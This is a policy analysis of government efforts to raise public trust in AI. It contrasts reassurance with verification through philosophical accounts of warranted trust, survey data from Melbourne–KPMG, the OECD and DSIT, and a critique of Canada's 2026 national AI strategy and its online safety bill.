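# Official campaigns to raise public trust in AI and the problem of warranted trust

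## Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Public trust in artificial intelligence is the public's willingness to rely on AI systems and on the companies and public bodies that run them. Governments usually measure it by survey, and many regard a low figure as an obstacle to adoption by people, firms and public offices. They try to raise trust through courses in AI literacy (the knowledge and skill to use AI systems and judge their outputs), labels for approved products, state institutes that test advanced models, and new laws. A government has a trust target if it states or implies that the survey figure should rise.

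An official can meet a target for public trust in AI without making any system more reliable. Advertising, a minister's assurances or a year without bad headlines may raise the trust score. People then rely more on both good and bad systems. Whether they benefit depends on how many of the systems deserve that reliance and how much harm the others do. Governments faced the same problem earlier with food, vaccines and banks.

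### Trust and reliance

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, but most of them start from risk. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the moral philosopher Annette Baier (1986) described trust as accepted vulnerability, in which a person leaves someone else in a position to do harm, confident that the other person will not. She distinguished this from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his routine, not on any good will toward them. People can also keep relying on a source they no longer trust, as shoppers might if they learned that someone had poisoned products at the local shop but had nowhere else to buy food.

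The political theorist Russell Hardin instead based trust on self-interest. On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a customer can trust a mechanic who wants the customer to come back, since the mechanic then has a selfish reason to do the repair properly. The encyclopedia objects that this describes only reliability. An employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He would count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

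The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem. Baier's good will is awkward to look for in software, though it is fair to ask it of the companies and officials behind the software. Policy debates mostly use a looser sense of trust, which this report also uses. In this sense, trust is reliance under uncertainty, a willingness to depend on something that may fail when failure would do harm. This definition keeps two features of the philosophers' accounts, that the person trusting has something to lose and that they trust someone or something to do a particular thing.

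*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines a user as trusting a model when the user believes it can keep to some "contract", stated or unstated, and accepts exposure to its mistakes. A loan officer might trust a credit-scoring model to predict defaults but not to treat applicants of different races alike. Under this definition, an experiment that asks people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust, because an error would do no harm.

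Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that a system or institution actually has. Trust is a person's attitude towards it, and either can exist without the other.

### Warranted trust and misplaced trust

People can trust a model that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is, so it matters what their trust depends on. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the trustworthiness of the model causes it. Their example is a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so a good interface is some evidence of a good model. But a user who trusts the program for its looks would go on trusting it if someone quietly degraded its predictions, so that trust is unwarranted. A user who trusts it because its predictions keep coming true would notice the change and trust it less. As a practical example of the danger,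 Jacovi and Miller cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues on a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

To apply this definition, researchers measure people's trust in a model, then make the model worse or better, or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A single measurement isn't enough because it shows only how much people trust the model, not why.

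Unwarranted trust can be harmless, as when someone trusts a reliable system for a bad reason and the system stays reliable. Misplaced trust is trust in something that is not reliable enough for its intended use. Misplaced distrust is the refusal to rely on something that is reliable enough, which loses its benefits. Researchers who study automation call the results misuse and disuse, and they describe trust that matches trustworthiness as calibrated. Even warranted trust can occasionally be misplaced, because good evidence sometimes misleads. Distrust can also be warranted, and Jacovi and Miller think developers should want it to be. Users who know that a model cannot do a certain job can still use it for the jobs it can do.

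The same causal idea separates two methods governments use to raise trust, reassurance and verification. Reassurance is communication or symbols meant to raise trust that would look the same if the thing were unreliable, such as a slogan, a spokesman's expression of confidence or a seal that every applicant receives. The message may well be true, but the public would receive it either way. Verification is testing, inspection or audit that the thing examined can fail, with the result disclosed or acted on. By Jacovi and Miller's strict standard, an evaluation is itself trustworthy only if a system needs the ability being tested in order to pass. An audit that nobody ever fails, or whose bad results are neither disclosed nor acted on, is closer to reassurance.

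### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher and member of the British House of Lords, has argued since the early 2000s that more trust is the wrong aim. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), one of that year's Reith Lectures on the BBC, starts from the point that trust comes without guarantees, because people who have proof do not need to trust. O'Neill concludes that some trust will always go wrong, and that the sensible aim is to place it "with good judgement" rather than blindly, as small children do. In a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called more trust "a stupid aim".

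Much of the argument rests on two cases from O'Neill's 2009 lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Clients of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who defrauded them of billions of dollars, trusted too much, while parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the diseases trusted too little. A general rise in trust would have helped the parents but brought Madoff more victims, and a general fall would have done the reverse. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing for business leaders, therefore recommends seeking both well placed trust and well placed mistrust.

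To place trust well, people must judge whether someone is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill might trust a schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Questions about trust in teachers or politicians in general ignore such distinctions. In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness*, O'Neill adds that the answers are useful mainly to people who want to influence others, such as political parties and advertisers, and are little or no help to anyone deciding whom to trust.

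On this account, institutions owe the public evidence that people can use. Publishing more information is not enough, because it may overwhelm readers with material they cannot assess, and officials who know that everything they write will become public may write blandly or less truthfully. O'Neill wants audits and reports both to give institutions a reason to perform well, by exposing and punishing those that do not, and to help non-experts decide whether to rely on them. Many audits and reports do neither. In the lectures, O'Neill recommends "intelligent accountability", in which independent people with enough time and experience examine an institution's work and report on it. An institution can also provide evidence by exposing itself to loss if it performs badly. O'Neill's example is a shop that lets customers return socks without asking questions. A shop with bad socks could not keep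 that promise for long, so the promise is evidence of the socks' quality.

The claim that accountability has damaged trust needs better support than the polls O'Neill cited. In the 2009 lecture, she presented it as a startling fact that polls had shown trust declining over decades of heavier accountability. But in the 2013 talk she found little evidence of any decline in the polls, and in the 2002 lectures she had already doubted that what people tell pollsters reflects where they actually place their trust. The argument about the aim still holds whether trust is rising or falling.

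### Trust in those who police AI

O'Neill's advice assumes that people can check trustworthiness. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that the public can't do this for AI. People seldom choose the AI systems that affect them. A bank or a government office applies a system to them, often without their noticing. To judge each system, they would need technical expertise and would have to know when it was in use, and the number of systems keeps growing. Because most people also can't refuse these systems, Knowles and Richards argue, public distrust puts little commercial pressure on developers to do better.

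Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust or distrust only "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that bind those who build and use AI, together with the people who have the power and resources to enforce them. They take the idea from sociologists of modern institutions, especially Anthony Giddens. Most patients cannot assess a doctor's training, but they recognise the white coat and assume that medicine has standards and that somebody can discipline a doctor who breaks them. AI has had few such standards and little enforcement, and Knowles and Richards regard public distrust as a response to that lack. They argue that explaining to citizens how a model works will not remove this distrust, and may increase it by suggesting that citizens have to vet the systems themselves. They would give the technical documents to expert auditors with the authority to act on them.

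The public sees only the behaviour of the people who represent the system, which Knowles and Richards, borrowing a term from sociology, call facework. They suggest that facework can build trust, as when a regulator announces the withdrawal of a harmful system, or a company displays a certificate and explains how rigorous the certification was. It can also erode trust, as when companies certify themselves, failures are covered up, or people make grand promises about what AI will one day do.

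This describes most people's situation better than the idea that each citizen inspects the evidence. But it raises the original problem again, this time about the institutions that vouch for AI. A regulator that inspects almost nothing can still issue certificates and press releases. Knowles and Richards count certification as good facework only "if it represents a genuine auditing process", and an outsider cannot see whether it does. Jacovi and Miller allow that non-experts can gain warranted trust in a model through expert opinion, but they note that whether the expert is trustworthy is then a question about people. O'Neill had asked whether auditors, examiners and police are trustworthy, and found no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians. Knowles and Richards conclude more hopefully that seeking to earn trust forces one to become more trustworthy. They give no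 evidence for this, and it seems doubtful wherever there is an easier way to win trust.

Still, the test for warranted trust applies to regulators as well as to models. For a regulator, the test is whether public trust would fall if its inspectors stopped working. Lay people cannot read a technical audit, but they can notice whether a regulator ever refuses a product, names a failing company or publishes a finding that embarrasses the government that funds the regulator. As with the shop's promise about the socks, the regulator risks losing something by these acts. Baier proposed a related check, that morally sound trust should survive each side learning what the other is relying on. If people trust a regulator only because they do not know how rarely it inspects anything, their trust fails that check.

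### A worked example

A simple example illustrates the difference between raising trust and placing it better. Suppose a country has 100 AI services, 60 reliable and 40 unreliable, and people cannot tell them apart, so they trust half of each kind. They rely on 30 reliable services and 20 unreliable ones, and the trust score is 50%. If a correct judgement means trusting a reliable service or distrusting an unreliable one, people judge 50 of the 100 correctly.

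The government then runs a reassurance campaign that raises trust in every service by 20 points, to 70%. Correct judgements rise only from 50 to 54, and only because most of the services are reliable. People now trust 28 unreliable services instead of 20.

Suppose instead that independent testers examine the services and publish the results. Trust in the reliable ones rises to 70%, and trust in the unreliable ones falls to 20% (some people miss or ignore the results). The score stays at 50%, so a government with a trust target would record no progress, even though people now judge 74 of the 100 services correctly.

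Counting correct judgements treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose that relying on a good service brings a gain of 1, relying on a bad one brings a loss of L, and not relying on a service brings neither gain nor loss. The totals are as follows.

| | Reliable services people trust | Unreliable services people trust | Trust score | Correct judgements | Total benefit | Total if L = 4 |
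|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50 | 30 − 20L | −50 |
| After the campaign | 42 | 28 | 70% | 54 | 42 − 28L | −70 |
| After published tests | 42 | 8 | 50% | 74 | 42 − 8L | +10 |

The campaign adds 12 good reliances and 8 bad ones, so it helps only if 12 is greater than 8L, that is, if L is below 1.5. It multiplies all reliance by 1.4, so it also multiplies the starting total by 1.4, whether that total is a gain or a loss. If a bad service does four times as much harm as a good one does good, the campaign turns a loss of 50 into a loss of 70. A scare that cut trust in every service to 30% would reduce the loss to 30, but it would also drive people away from 12 reliable services they had been using.

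If a service has probability p of being reliable, relying on it brings an average gain of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). For L = 4, the threshold is 80%. At the start, 60% of the services that people trust are reliable, and the campaign leaves this share unchanged because it raises trust in reliable and unreliable services by the same proportion. Published tests raise the share to 84%, just above the threshold. The tests must distinguish reliable from unreliable services fairly well, because when trust in reliable services is 70%, trust in unreliable ones must fall below about 26% for the total gain to be positive.

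In the example, testing does better than a campaign at every value of L, partly because tests are assumed to raise trust in good services as much as a campaign would, which may not be true. If tests left trust in reliable services at 50% and only cut trust in unreliable ones to 20%, the total would be 30 − 8L, and the campaign would do better wherever L was below 0.6. There is thus a case for reassurance when most services are sound and the bad ones do little damage. An app that recommends films may fit that description, but a tool that checks drug doses does not. If L were 99 for such a tool, relying on it would be worthwhile only if the chance that it was reliable exceeded 99%.

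## How governments measure public trust in AI

One of the broadest surveys of public trust in AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that helped pay for it. The study surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Canada's government cites the country's ranking in the study in its 2026 AI strategy.

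### The Melbourne–KPMG study

The survey drew between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country from volunteer panels run by Dynata, a survey company. The researchers matched each sample to national statistics on age, gender and region, but some samples differed a good deal from the population in other respects. Respondents in emerging economies tended to be better educated than the general population, and 87% of those in India had a university degree. People over 65 were underrepresented in eight countries, and the Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were too urban. These differences matter because younger, richer and more educated people trust AI more. The researchers found that the differences in trust between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but such adjustments cannot account for the views of people who are not online.

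The trust score combines answers to seven questions, each on a seven-point scale. Respondents rated, for example, how willing they were to rely on information from an AI system, to share information about themselves with it, and to "trust AI systems". These questions come close to the definition of trust as reliance under uncertainty. Each person answered about one randomly assigned subject: AI in general, generative AI (which produces text, images and other content on request), AI that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment, or AI that helps managers with hiring and promotion.

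Overall, 46% were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The report's headline figure of 54% "wary" is the sum of the last two groups, and the 46% includes people who were only "somewhat willing". In a separate set of questions, 58% agreed that AI systems are trustworthy. More people believed that the systems give accurate and useful output (65%) than that they are safe and ethical (52%). These answers are also opinions and don't measure how accurate or safe the systems are.

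In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The share was highest in Nigeria, at 79%, and lowest in Finland, at 25%. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% by the end of 2024, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Over the same period, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%.

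Adoption in these countries grew while trust fell, which is hard to reconcile with the view that low trust holds back adoption, although individuals who trust AI more do use it more often. Among the 27% of employees who never use AI at work, 58% said it was not helpful or not needed for their job. Only 12% mentioned a lack of trust, which is about 3% of all employees. In some advanced economies, including the United States and Australia, 15% to 20% of non-users cited a lack of trust.

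Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell because people had used AI more and seen its errors, and they call the change among employees a "healthy recalibration". They may be right, but a government with a trust target would have had to record the same change as a failure. The survey doesn't show whether the fall was warranted, because it didn't measure how reliable the systems were in either year.

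### Employees who do not check

The study's questions about work come closest to measuring misplaced trust. Among employees who use AI, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Both figures include people who answered "rarely". Without them, the figures fall to 42% and 31%. The rates were higher among students, of whom 76% had relied on unchecked output and about two-thirds had made mistakes.

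The researchers think that many of the mistakes come from using false output. That is plausible, but they asked about skipped checks and mistakes separately, and do not show that the people who skipped the checks were the ones who made the mistakes. Leaving an answer unchecked also does not always mean that trust is misplaced, since checking a reliable tool on a trivial task may waste time. However, people tend to under-report behaviour that reflects badly on them, so the true figures may be higher.

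The team then built a statistical model of the factors associated with how often employees use AI and how critically they engage with it, for instance by verifying its output or considering its limits before making a decision. The figures below are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.41 means that, with the other factors in the model equal, employees who score one standard deviation higher on the first measure tend to score 0.41 standard deviations higher on the second.

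| | Frequency of AI use at work | Critical engagement with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Benefits from AI at work | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Trust in AI at work | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Employer's rules and oversight for AI | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Negative effects of AI at work | −0.05 | 0.06 |

Among employees who were alike in the other respects, those who trusted AI more used it barely more often but were noticeably less critical of it. If trust caused these differences, a campaign that raised only trust would lead employees to use AI slightly more and check it considerably less. As the researchers warn, the data cannot show that trust was the cause. They come from a single survey, and the influence could run the other way, since people who rarely check AI's output see fewer of its errors and have less reason to lose trust.

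On these figures, AI literacy looks like a better aim, because it is associated with both more use and more care. But the measure depends largely on how people rate their own abilities. Of the whole sample, 55% believed they could evaluate the accuracy of AI's answers, and the researchers did not test whether they could. Employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% versus 40%), but also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% versus 46%). The second difference remained after accounting for how often people used AI. The researchers suggest that trained staff may trust AI too much, or may feel entitled to decide for themselves how to use it.

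### What a country's rank can show

The ranking exaggerates small differences. Canada, Australia, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and New Zealand all had an average trust score of 3.6 out of 7, to one decimal place, so they share places 39 to 43. If Canada had scored one-tenth of a point higher, it would have shared places 34 to 39. Of the 47 countries, 21 scored between 3.5 and 3.9. With about 1,000 respondents, a result of 35% would have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points even if the sample were random, and a volunteer panel is not a random sample. The ranking can reliably distinguish countries that are far apart, such as Nigeria and Finland, but not Canada from the countries ranked near it.

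A country's ranking also depends on the question. Finland and Japan came last for willingness to trust AI, but New Zealand and Australia had the fewest strongly favourable answers on whether people accept or approve of its use.

Trust also depends on what people have in mind when they hear "AI". It was highest for AI in healthcare, at 52%, and lowest for AI in hiring and promotion, at 42%. Yet only 18% of those who answered about healthcare AI had any experience of it, compared with 50% for generative AI. People most trusted the application they had encountered least, perhaps because they trust doctors. The wording may also have raised trust in healthcare AI, since respondents first read that it is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which presents the improvement as fact. People who answered about AI in general had to decide for themselves what the term covered, and nearly half of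 all respondents did not know that social media platforms use AI. A Nigerian who thinks of a free tutor and a Finn who thinks of automated welfare decisions could give different answers even if they agreed about both uses.

Comparing countries is also difficult because people in some countries are more likely to agree with a survey's statements or choose the ends of a scale, even when the survey is carefully translated. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between emerging and advanced economies, though. If people in emerging economies just favoured high answers, they should also have reported more concern about AI's risks, but the proportions were almost equal (78% and 79%).

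Trust in institutions probably explains more. In the researchers' model, trust in AI was most strongly associated with the beliefs that current safeguards are adequate and that companies, governments and other bodies will develop and use AI in the public interest. This combined factor had a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for concern about risks. A country may therefore rank high because its people think well of their government and of large companies, whatever the quality of the AI they use. Where criticising the government is risky, some people may also give guarded answers.

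People's confidence in AI safeguards seems to depend little on knowing about them. While 43% considered current laws and safeguards adequate, 83% were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so many people must have approved of rules they did not know about. People in countries covered by the European Union's AI Act, which had entered into force in August 2024, were no more likely than people in other advanced economies to know of such rules or to consider them adequate. This shows that a legislature can pass a major law without visibly changing the score, but it is not a fair test of the Act, whose first obligations applied only from February 2025, after the survey had closed.

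Most importantly, the study did not compare people's trust with how well the AI systems performed, so its results cannot show how much of that trust was warranted. Trust could be too high, too low or about right in both Nigeria (79%) and Finland (25%). The survey is better suited to showing how opinion within one country changes when the same questions are repeated, and which uses of AI make people uneasy.

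### Trust in the system, its maker and its regulator

Because the public can rarely judge AI systems directly, a useful survey would separately measure trust in a system, in the company that made it and in the authority that regulates it. Gillespie and colleagues did this in part, measuring both trust in AI itself and confidence in five kinds of organisation "to develop and use" AI in the public interest. In advanced economies, 64% had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies and 58% in their government. But the survey did not ask separately about developing AI and using it, or about confidence in the government as a regulator. Respondents were asked whether the rules are adequate, which does not show whether they trust anyone to enforce them competently.

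The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, added questions on AI to its 2025 survey of trust in public institutions and published the results in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026). On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated their confidence that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. The OECD counted scores of 6 or more as confident.

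| Expected result of government use of AI | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

This is more informative than a single trust score, because it shows what people expect AI to do well and badly. The OECD then sorts respondents into four groups based on their answers. The largest group, 35% of respondents, was not confident of any of the six outcomes, and the OECD calls it very sceptical. That label is too strong, since the group also includes anyone who chose the midpoint or "don't know" every time. For each outcome, about a quarter of people gave one of those two answers. The OECD warns that for many people "AI" may be a broad shorthand shaped by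 partial information, media stories and their general trust in government and technology.

Its findings support that warning. In a separate question, 42% thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. On average, they were confident of 0.75 more of the six results than similar people who thought this unlikely, the largest difference for any view of government in the analysis. But people who expected their country to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions were also confident of 0.39 more results, although cutting emissions has no obvious bearing on whether an agency's software treats applicants fairly. The OECD says both answers may reflect a general judgement of whether the government can handle difficult problems.

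The OECD found no pattern across countries linking high trust in government to optimism about government AI. Norway's results varied greatly between surveys. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, it had one of the highest levels of trust in AI of any advanced economy, and most Norwegians had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI. In the OECD survey, Norway was among the countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence in the government's use of AI. Finland ranked last in the Melbourne–KPMG study but had one of the OECD's highest shares of people who expected the government to regulate new technology well (56%), and 79% of Finns believed that public agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes. A minister who saw only Finland's rank might conclude that Finns needed reassurance about their institutions, which they already trusted more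 than most people do.

Britain's official survey has a stronger sample. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in the first of a planned annual series by DSIT (2026), wrote to randomly chosen addresses and offered a paper form to people who could not or would not answer online. It obtained usable answers from 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026, though only about 21% of the adults at those addresses responded. (An older British series, the Public Attitudes to Data and AI tracker, had run for four waves.)

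The published AI results include no general question about trust in AI. They show that 59% of people had used generative AI in the previous three months, and 74% were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate. On a scale of 1 to 10, 58% rated AI's effect on society from 4 to 7. The results also show that 80% agreed legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, but not whether people trust those who would write and enforce it.

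When DSIT does ask about trust, it names both the organisation and the task, much as O'Neill recommends. In its survey, 75% of adults trusted banks a great deal or a fair amount to keep their personal data safe, compared with 60% for government departments, 35% for big technology companies and 18% for social media companies. Only 38% trusted ministers and members of parliament to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 75% for university scientists, so ministers who vouch for AI may persuade few people. The survey also gives little reason to treat distrust as the main barrier to adoption. Among people online who had not used generative AI, the most common reason was a preference for doing things without it (44%). Worry about privacy or security came next (33%), and 31% cited worry about accuracy.

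The polling company Ipsos separates the three kinds of trust more clearly in its international survey series, which Stanford University's AI Index reports each year. It has asked people whether they trust AI not to discriminate, whether they trust that companies that use AI will protect their data, and whether they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. But the question about companies covers those that use AI, which often did not develop the AI themselves.

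| Survey | Trust in AI systems | Trust in makers or users of AI | Trust in regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Yes, for four kinds of AI | Yes, but making and using AI are combined | Only whether the rules are adequate |
| OECD | Not apart from the agencies using them | Government agencies only | Yes, for new technology in general |
| DSIT | No, only use, benefits and risks | Only for data safety, not for AI | Only whether new laws are needed |
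| Ipsos | Yes, on discrimination | Companies that use AI, on data protection | Yes, for the respondent's own government |

### What governments count as success

No government appears to have set a numerical target for public trust in AI, such as a percentage of people who should trust it by a given year. But governments imply a target when they describe low trust as a problem and promise measures to raise it.

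The OECD chapter lists public resistance among the risks of using AI in government, alongside ethical and operational failures, and closes with areas for action "to increase trust". Some of its advice would improve the systems, such as building in safeguards at every stage and evaluating effects on services and fairness. But it also recommends better public communication to reduce scepticism, which could work even if the systems did not improve. Scepticism is sometimes justified, as in the OECD's own example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government used an algorithm that disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or migrant backgrounds, and 26,000 families were wrongly accused of fraud. If a survey had found high public trust in that system before the scandal broke, officials with a trust target would have counted the result as a success, even though the trust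 was misplaced.

Other governments organize their AI plans partly around trust. The Australian Public Service's 2025 AI plan has three pillars: trust, people and tools. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its section on public trust mostly sets out duties for agencies that use AI in high-impact decisions. They must test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

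These duties are closer to verification than to reassurance, because a system can fail the tests. The memo does not ask agencies to measure public trust, so they can comply in full whether trust rises or falls. Agencies are therefore not tempted to try to raise a survey figure, but nobody has to find out whether the public knows about the tests or relies on the tested systems more than on others.

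An implied target has no upper limit, a disadvantage that a numerical target might avoid. Gillespie and colleagues write that high levels of trust and use are "not simply end goals" and that employees should match their trust to what a system can do. A government that took this seriously would need to know when trust was too high, and for which systems, but it could not learn this from any of these surveys. A ranking is even less help, because one of the 47 countries will always come last, even if people in all of them trust AI exactly as much as it deserves.

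## Canada's 2026 AI strategy

On 4 June 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy called AI for All. He listed trust as the first of its three principles, before opportunity and sovereignty, according to Law360 Canada's *Legislative, regulatory changes are coming*. The full text, the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), calls trust the strategy's "north star" and is unusually open about why the government wants the public's trust.

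### Why the government wants trust

The government argues that AI's benefits come from using it, and that people will not use a technology they think may harm them or their families. "To use it, they need to trust it," the government writes. Trust is therefore a means to adoption, and on this reasoning alone, even misplaced trust would be enough.

The government argues that too few Canadian businesses use AI. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, only 12% used it to produce goods or services. Among small and medium-sized businesses the figure was about 8%, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany. The government sees a deeper challenge behind these figures, concluding that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints". It cites the Melbourne–KPMG study, in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems and 44th on AI training and literacy.

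The binding constraint on adoption is the one whose easing would raise adoption, while easing the others would change little. A ranking cannot show that distrust is that constraint. Canada's 42nd place falls within a five-way tie, and even a precise rank would not show that distrust causes low use.

Some of the government's own figures suggest otherwise. Canada ranks 15th in the world for use of AI by individuals, at 37%, despite ranking near the bottom for trust. Among firms that have not adopted AI, 78% say they do not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The government says this "is not resistance; it is a translation problem", meaning that firms lack practical examples suited to their business. It also lists cost, access to expertise and uncertainty about where to start as barriers for smaller firms. Distrust may still play a part. For example, a shop might see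 no benefit in a chatbot because its customers would not trust one. But the government offers no evidence that trust matters more than the other barriers.

### Goals with and without numbers

The strategy's main goals differ in how precisely the government has defined them.

| Goal | Figure |
|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | From 12% to 60% by 2034 |
| New jobs through AI adoption | Up to 250,000 by 2031 |
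| AI-related jobs and work placements for young people | Up to 90,000 by 2031 |
| Increase in GDP | 3%, or nearly C$200 billion |
| Post-secondary students reached with AI literacy material | 1 million |
| Schoolteachers trained | More than 3,000 |
| Protection from AI risks and online harms | None |
| Reliability of AI systems | None |
| Public trust in AI | None |

The government commits to less than some of its numbers suggest. It promises "up to" 90,000 jobs, so a much smaller number would not break the promise. It also lists "up to" 250,000 jobs among the strategy's outcomes, but projects "over" 250,000 later in the same document.

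The adoption target is firmer, and it is ambitious. To reach 60% by 2034, the share of businesses using AI would have to rise by more than five percentage points a year. Firms' plans implied a rise of about 2.5 points by mid-2026. The target also doesn't measure quality, so a company whose hiring tool ranks applicants badly counts towards the 60% as much as one whose tool ranks them well.

The strategy gives no figure for trust, but the government implies a target by treating Canada's rank as a problem to solve. The lack of any figure for protection or reliability is more serious. The government could have promised, for example, to test a certain share of the AI systems used in lending or health care, or to publish how many failed.

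The strategy makes one promise about performance that an outsider could check, which is that the federal government's AI systems will work equally well in English and French. But the government could keep this promise even if the systems gave equally poor answers in both languages.

### What the success stories measure

The government supports its case for adoption with examples of Canadian AI in use, but few of them include evidence of reliability. The best evidence concerns CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' data and warns staff when someone is likely to deteriorate. The government cites a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* that found 26% fewer unexpected deaths on the ward after the hospital began using it, but does not mention how often the system raises false alarms.

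The strategy describes Jenkins, an AI scribe that drafts a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient, quite differently. Hundreds of emergency doctors in Alberta use Jenkins, and the government reports that they see up to 20% more patients per shift and that there are plans to extend the tool across the country. The strategy gives no figure for how often the notes leave out a symptom or record the wrong drug, although a doctor seeing more patients may have less time to catch such errors.

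Most of the other examples are similar. An industrial AI company reports 17% higher output on production lines, and a Saskatchewan farmer praises a soil map. In a survey of manufacturing and finance workers in seven countries, 80% said AI had improved their performance. These are reasons to try AI, but a reader cannot learn from them how often it fails.

### Whether a product could fail

The strategy includes several measures to build trust. They differ in whether a particular product could get a bad result, and in what would happen if it did.

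The Canadian AI Safety Institute comes closest to verification. The government plans to give it C$50 million to track emerging risks, do technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". If the institute publishes poor results and names the model, buyers can choose another. However, the government does not give the institute power to keep a model off the market, nor does it promise to stop buying models that do badly.

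Testing models would also miss many risks. A bank could build a bad lending system on a good model, or connect the model to the wrong data. The C$50 million equals the budget of a new programme for creators who use AI, and is a tenth of what the government will spend to expand its regional programme for AI adoption and commercialisation. Testing usually costs less than subsidies, so the difference alone does not prove that the government is neglecting testing.

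The Canada Trusted AI Certification programme is harder to judge, because the strategy devotes a single sentence to it. The programme is supposed to help Canadians identify trustworthy products, but the government does not explain what a product must do to qualify, who will test it or whether anyone can withdraw a certificate. The law professors Michael Geist, in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, and Ignacio Cofone, in the magazine *Policy Options*, describe the programme as voluntary. If they are right, the makers of the worst products can choose not to apply, and shoppers would not know whether an uncertified product had failed or its maker had never applied. The law firm BCF expects the programme to divide the market into two tiers.

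The government would also have a conflict of interest if it ran the programme itself. It plans to be a major customer of Canadian AI companies, promote them abroad and sometimes buy shares in them through a new C$500 million fund. Refusing a certificate to one of these companies might therefore reduce the value of a public investment. Independent testers and published refusals would lessen this problem, but the strategy mentions neither.

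The government will also renew funding for the Standards Council of Canada's AI programme. It wants the programme to support testing and certification and to help shape international standards. A good standard defines what counts as failure, but it has no effect on a bad product until someone tests the product and a customer or a law requires it to pass. The government presents standards partly as a way into foreign markets, so exporters may be the first to face pressure to meet them.

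The government promises only to "work on" watermarking, which adds a signal to AI-generated content so that software can recognise where it came from. A watermark could help people avoid being fooled by a fake video if its maker used a tool that adds one. It cannot show whether a chatbot's answer is correct or give people grounds to reject an unreliable product.

The strategy discusses a stronger measure, the monitoring and reporting of AI incidents, which the government counts among the clear signals of safety it says people need. Regular reports of failures would give the public a reason to trust some systems less. But the strategy's list of actions includes neither incident monitoring nor a requirement that companies report incidents.

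### The online safety bill

The government relies on two bills for most of its binding protections. The first, Bill C-34, reached Parliament in June 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), it would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content, and have procedures for users in crisis, including those at risk of suicide or violence.

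According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), large social media platforms and major chatbots would need a safety plan that satisfied a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which could impose fines of millions of dollars. Social media services would also have to bar children under 16 from holding accounts until the Commission had approved their plans.

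This is much closer to verification than a certificate is, because the Commission could reject a plan and the company would lose young customers in the meantime. But a regulator can approve a good plan without finding out how the chatbot behaves. The bill also deals mainly with content that harms people, especially children, so it would do little about a chatbot that gave adults bad tax advice.

Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 key decisions to be made later, 19 by the cabinet and 31 by the Commission, which does not yet exist. These include which platforms the bill covers, which of those the age limit applies to, and what safeguards would exempt a platform from it.

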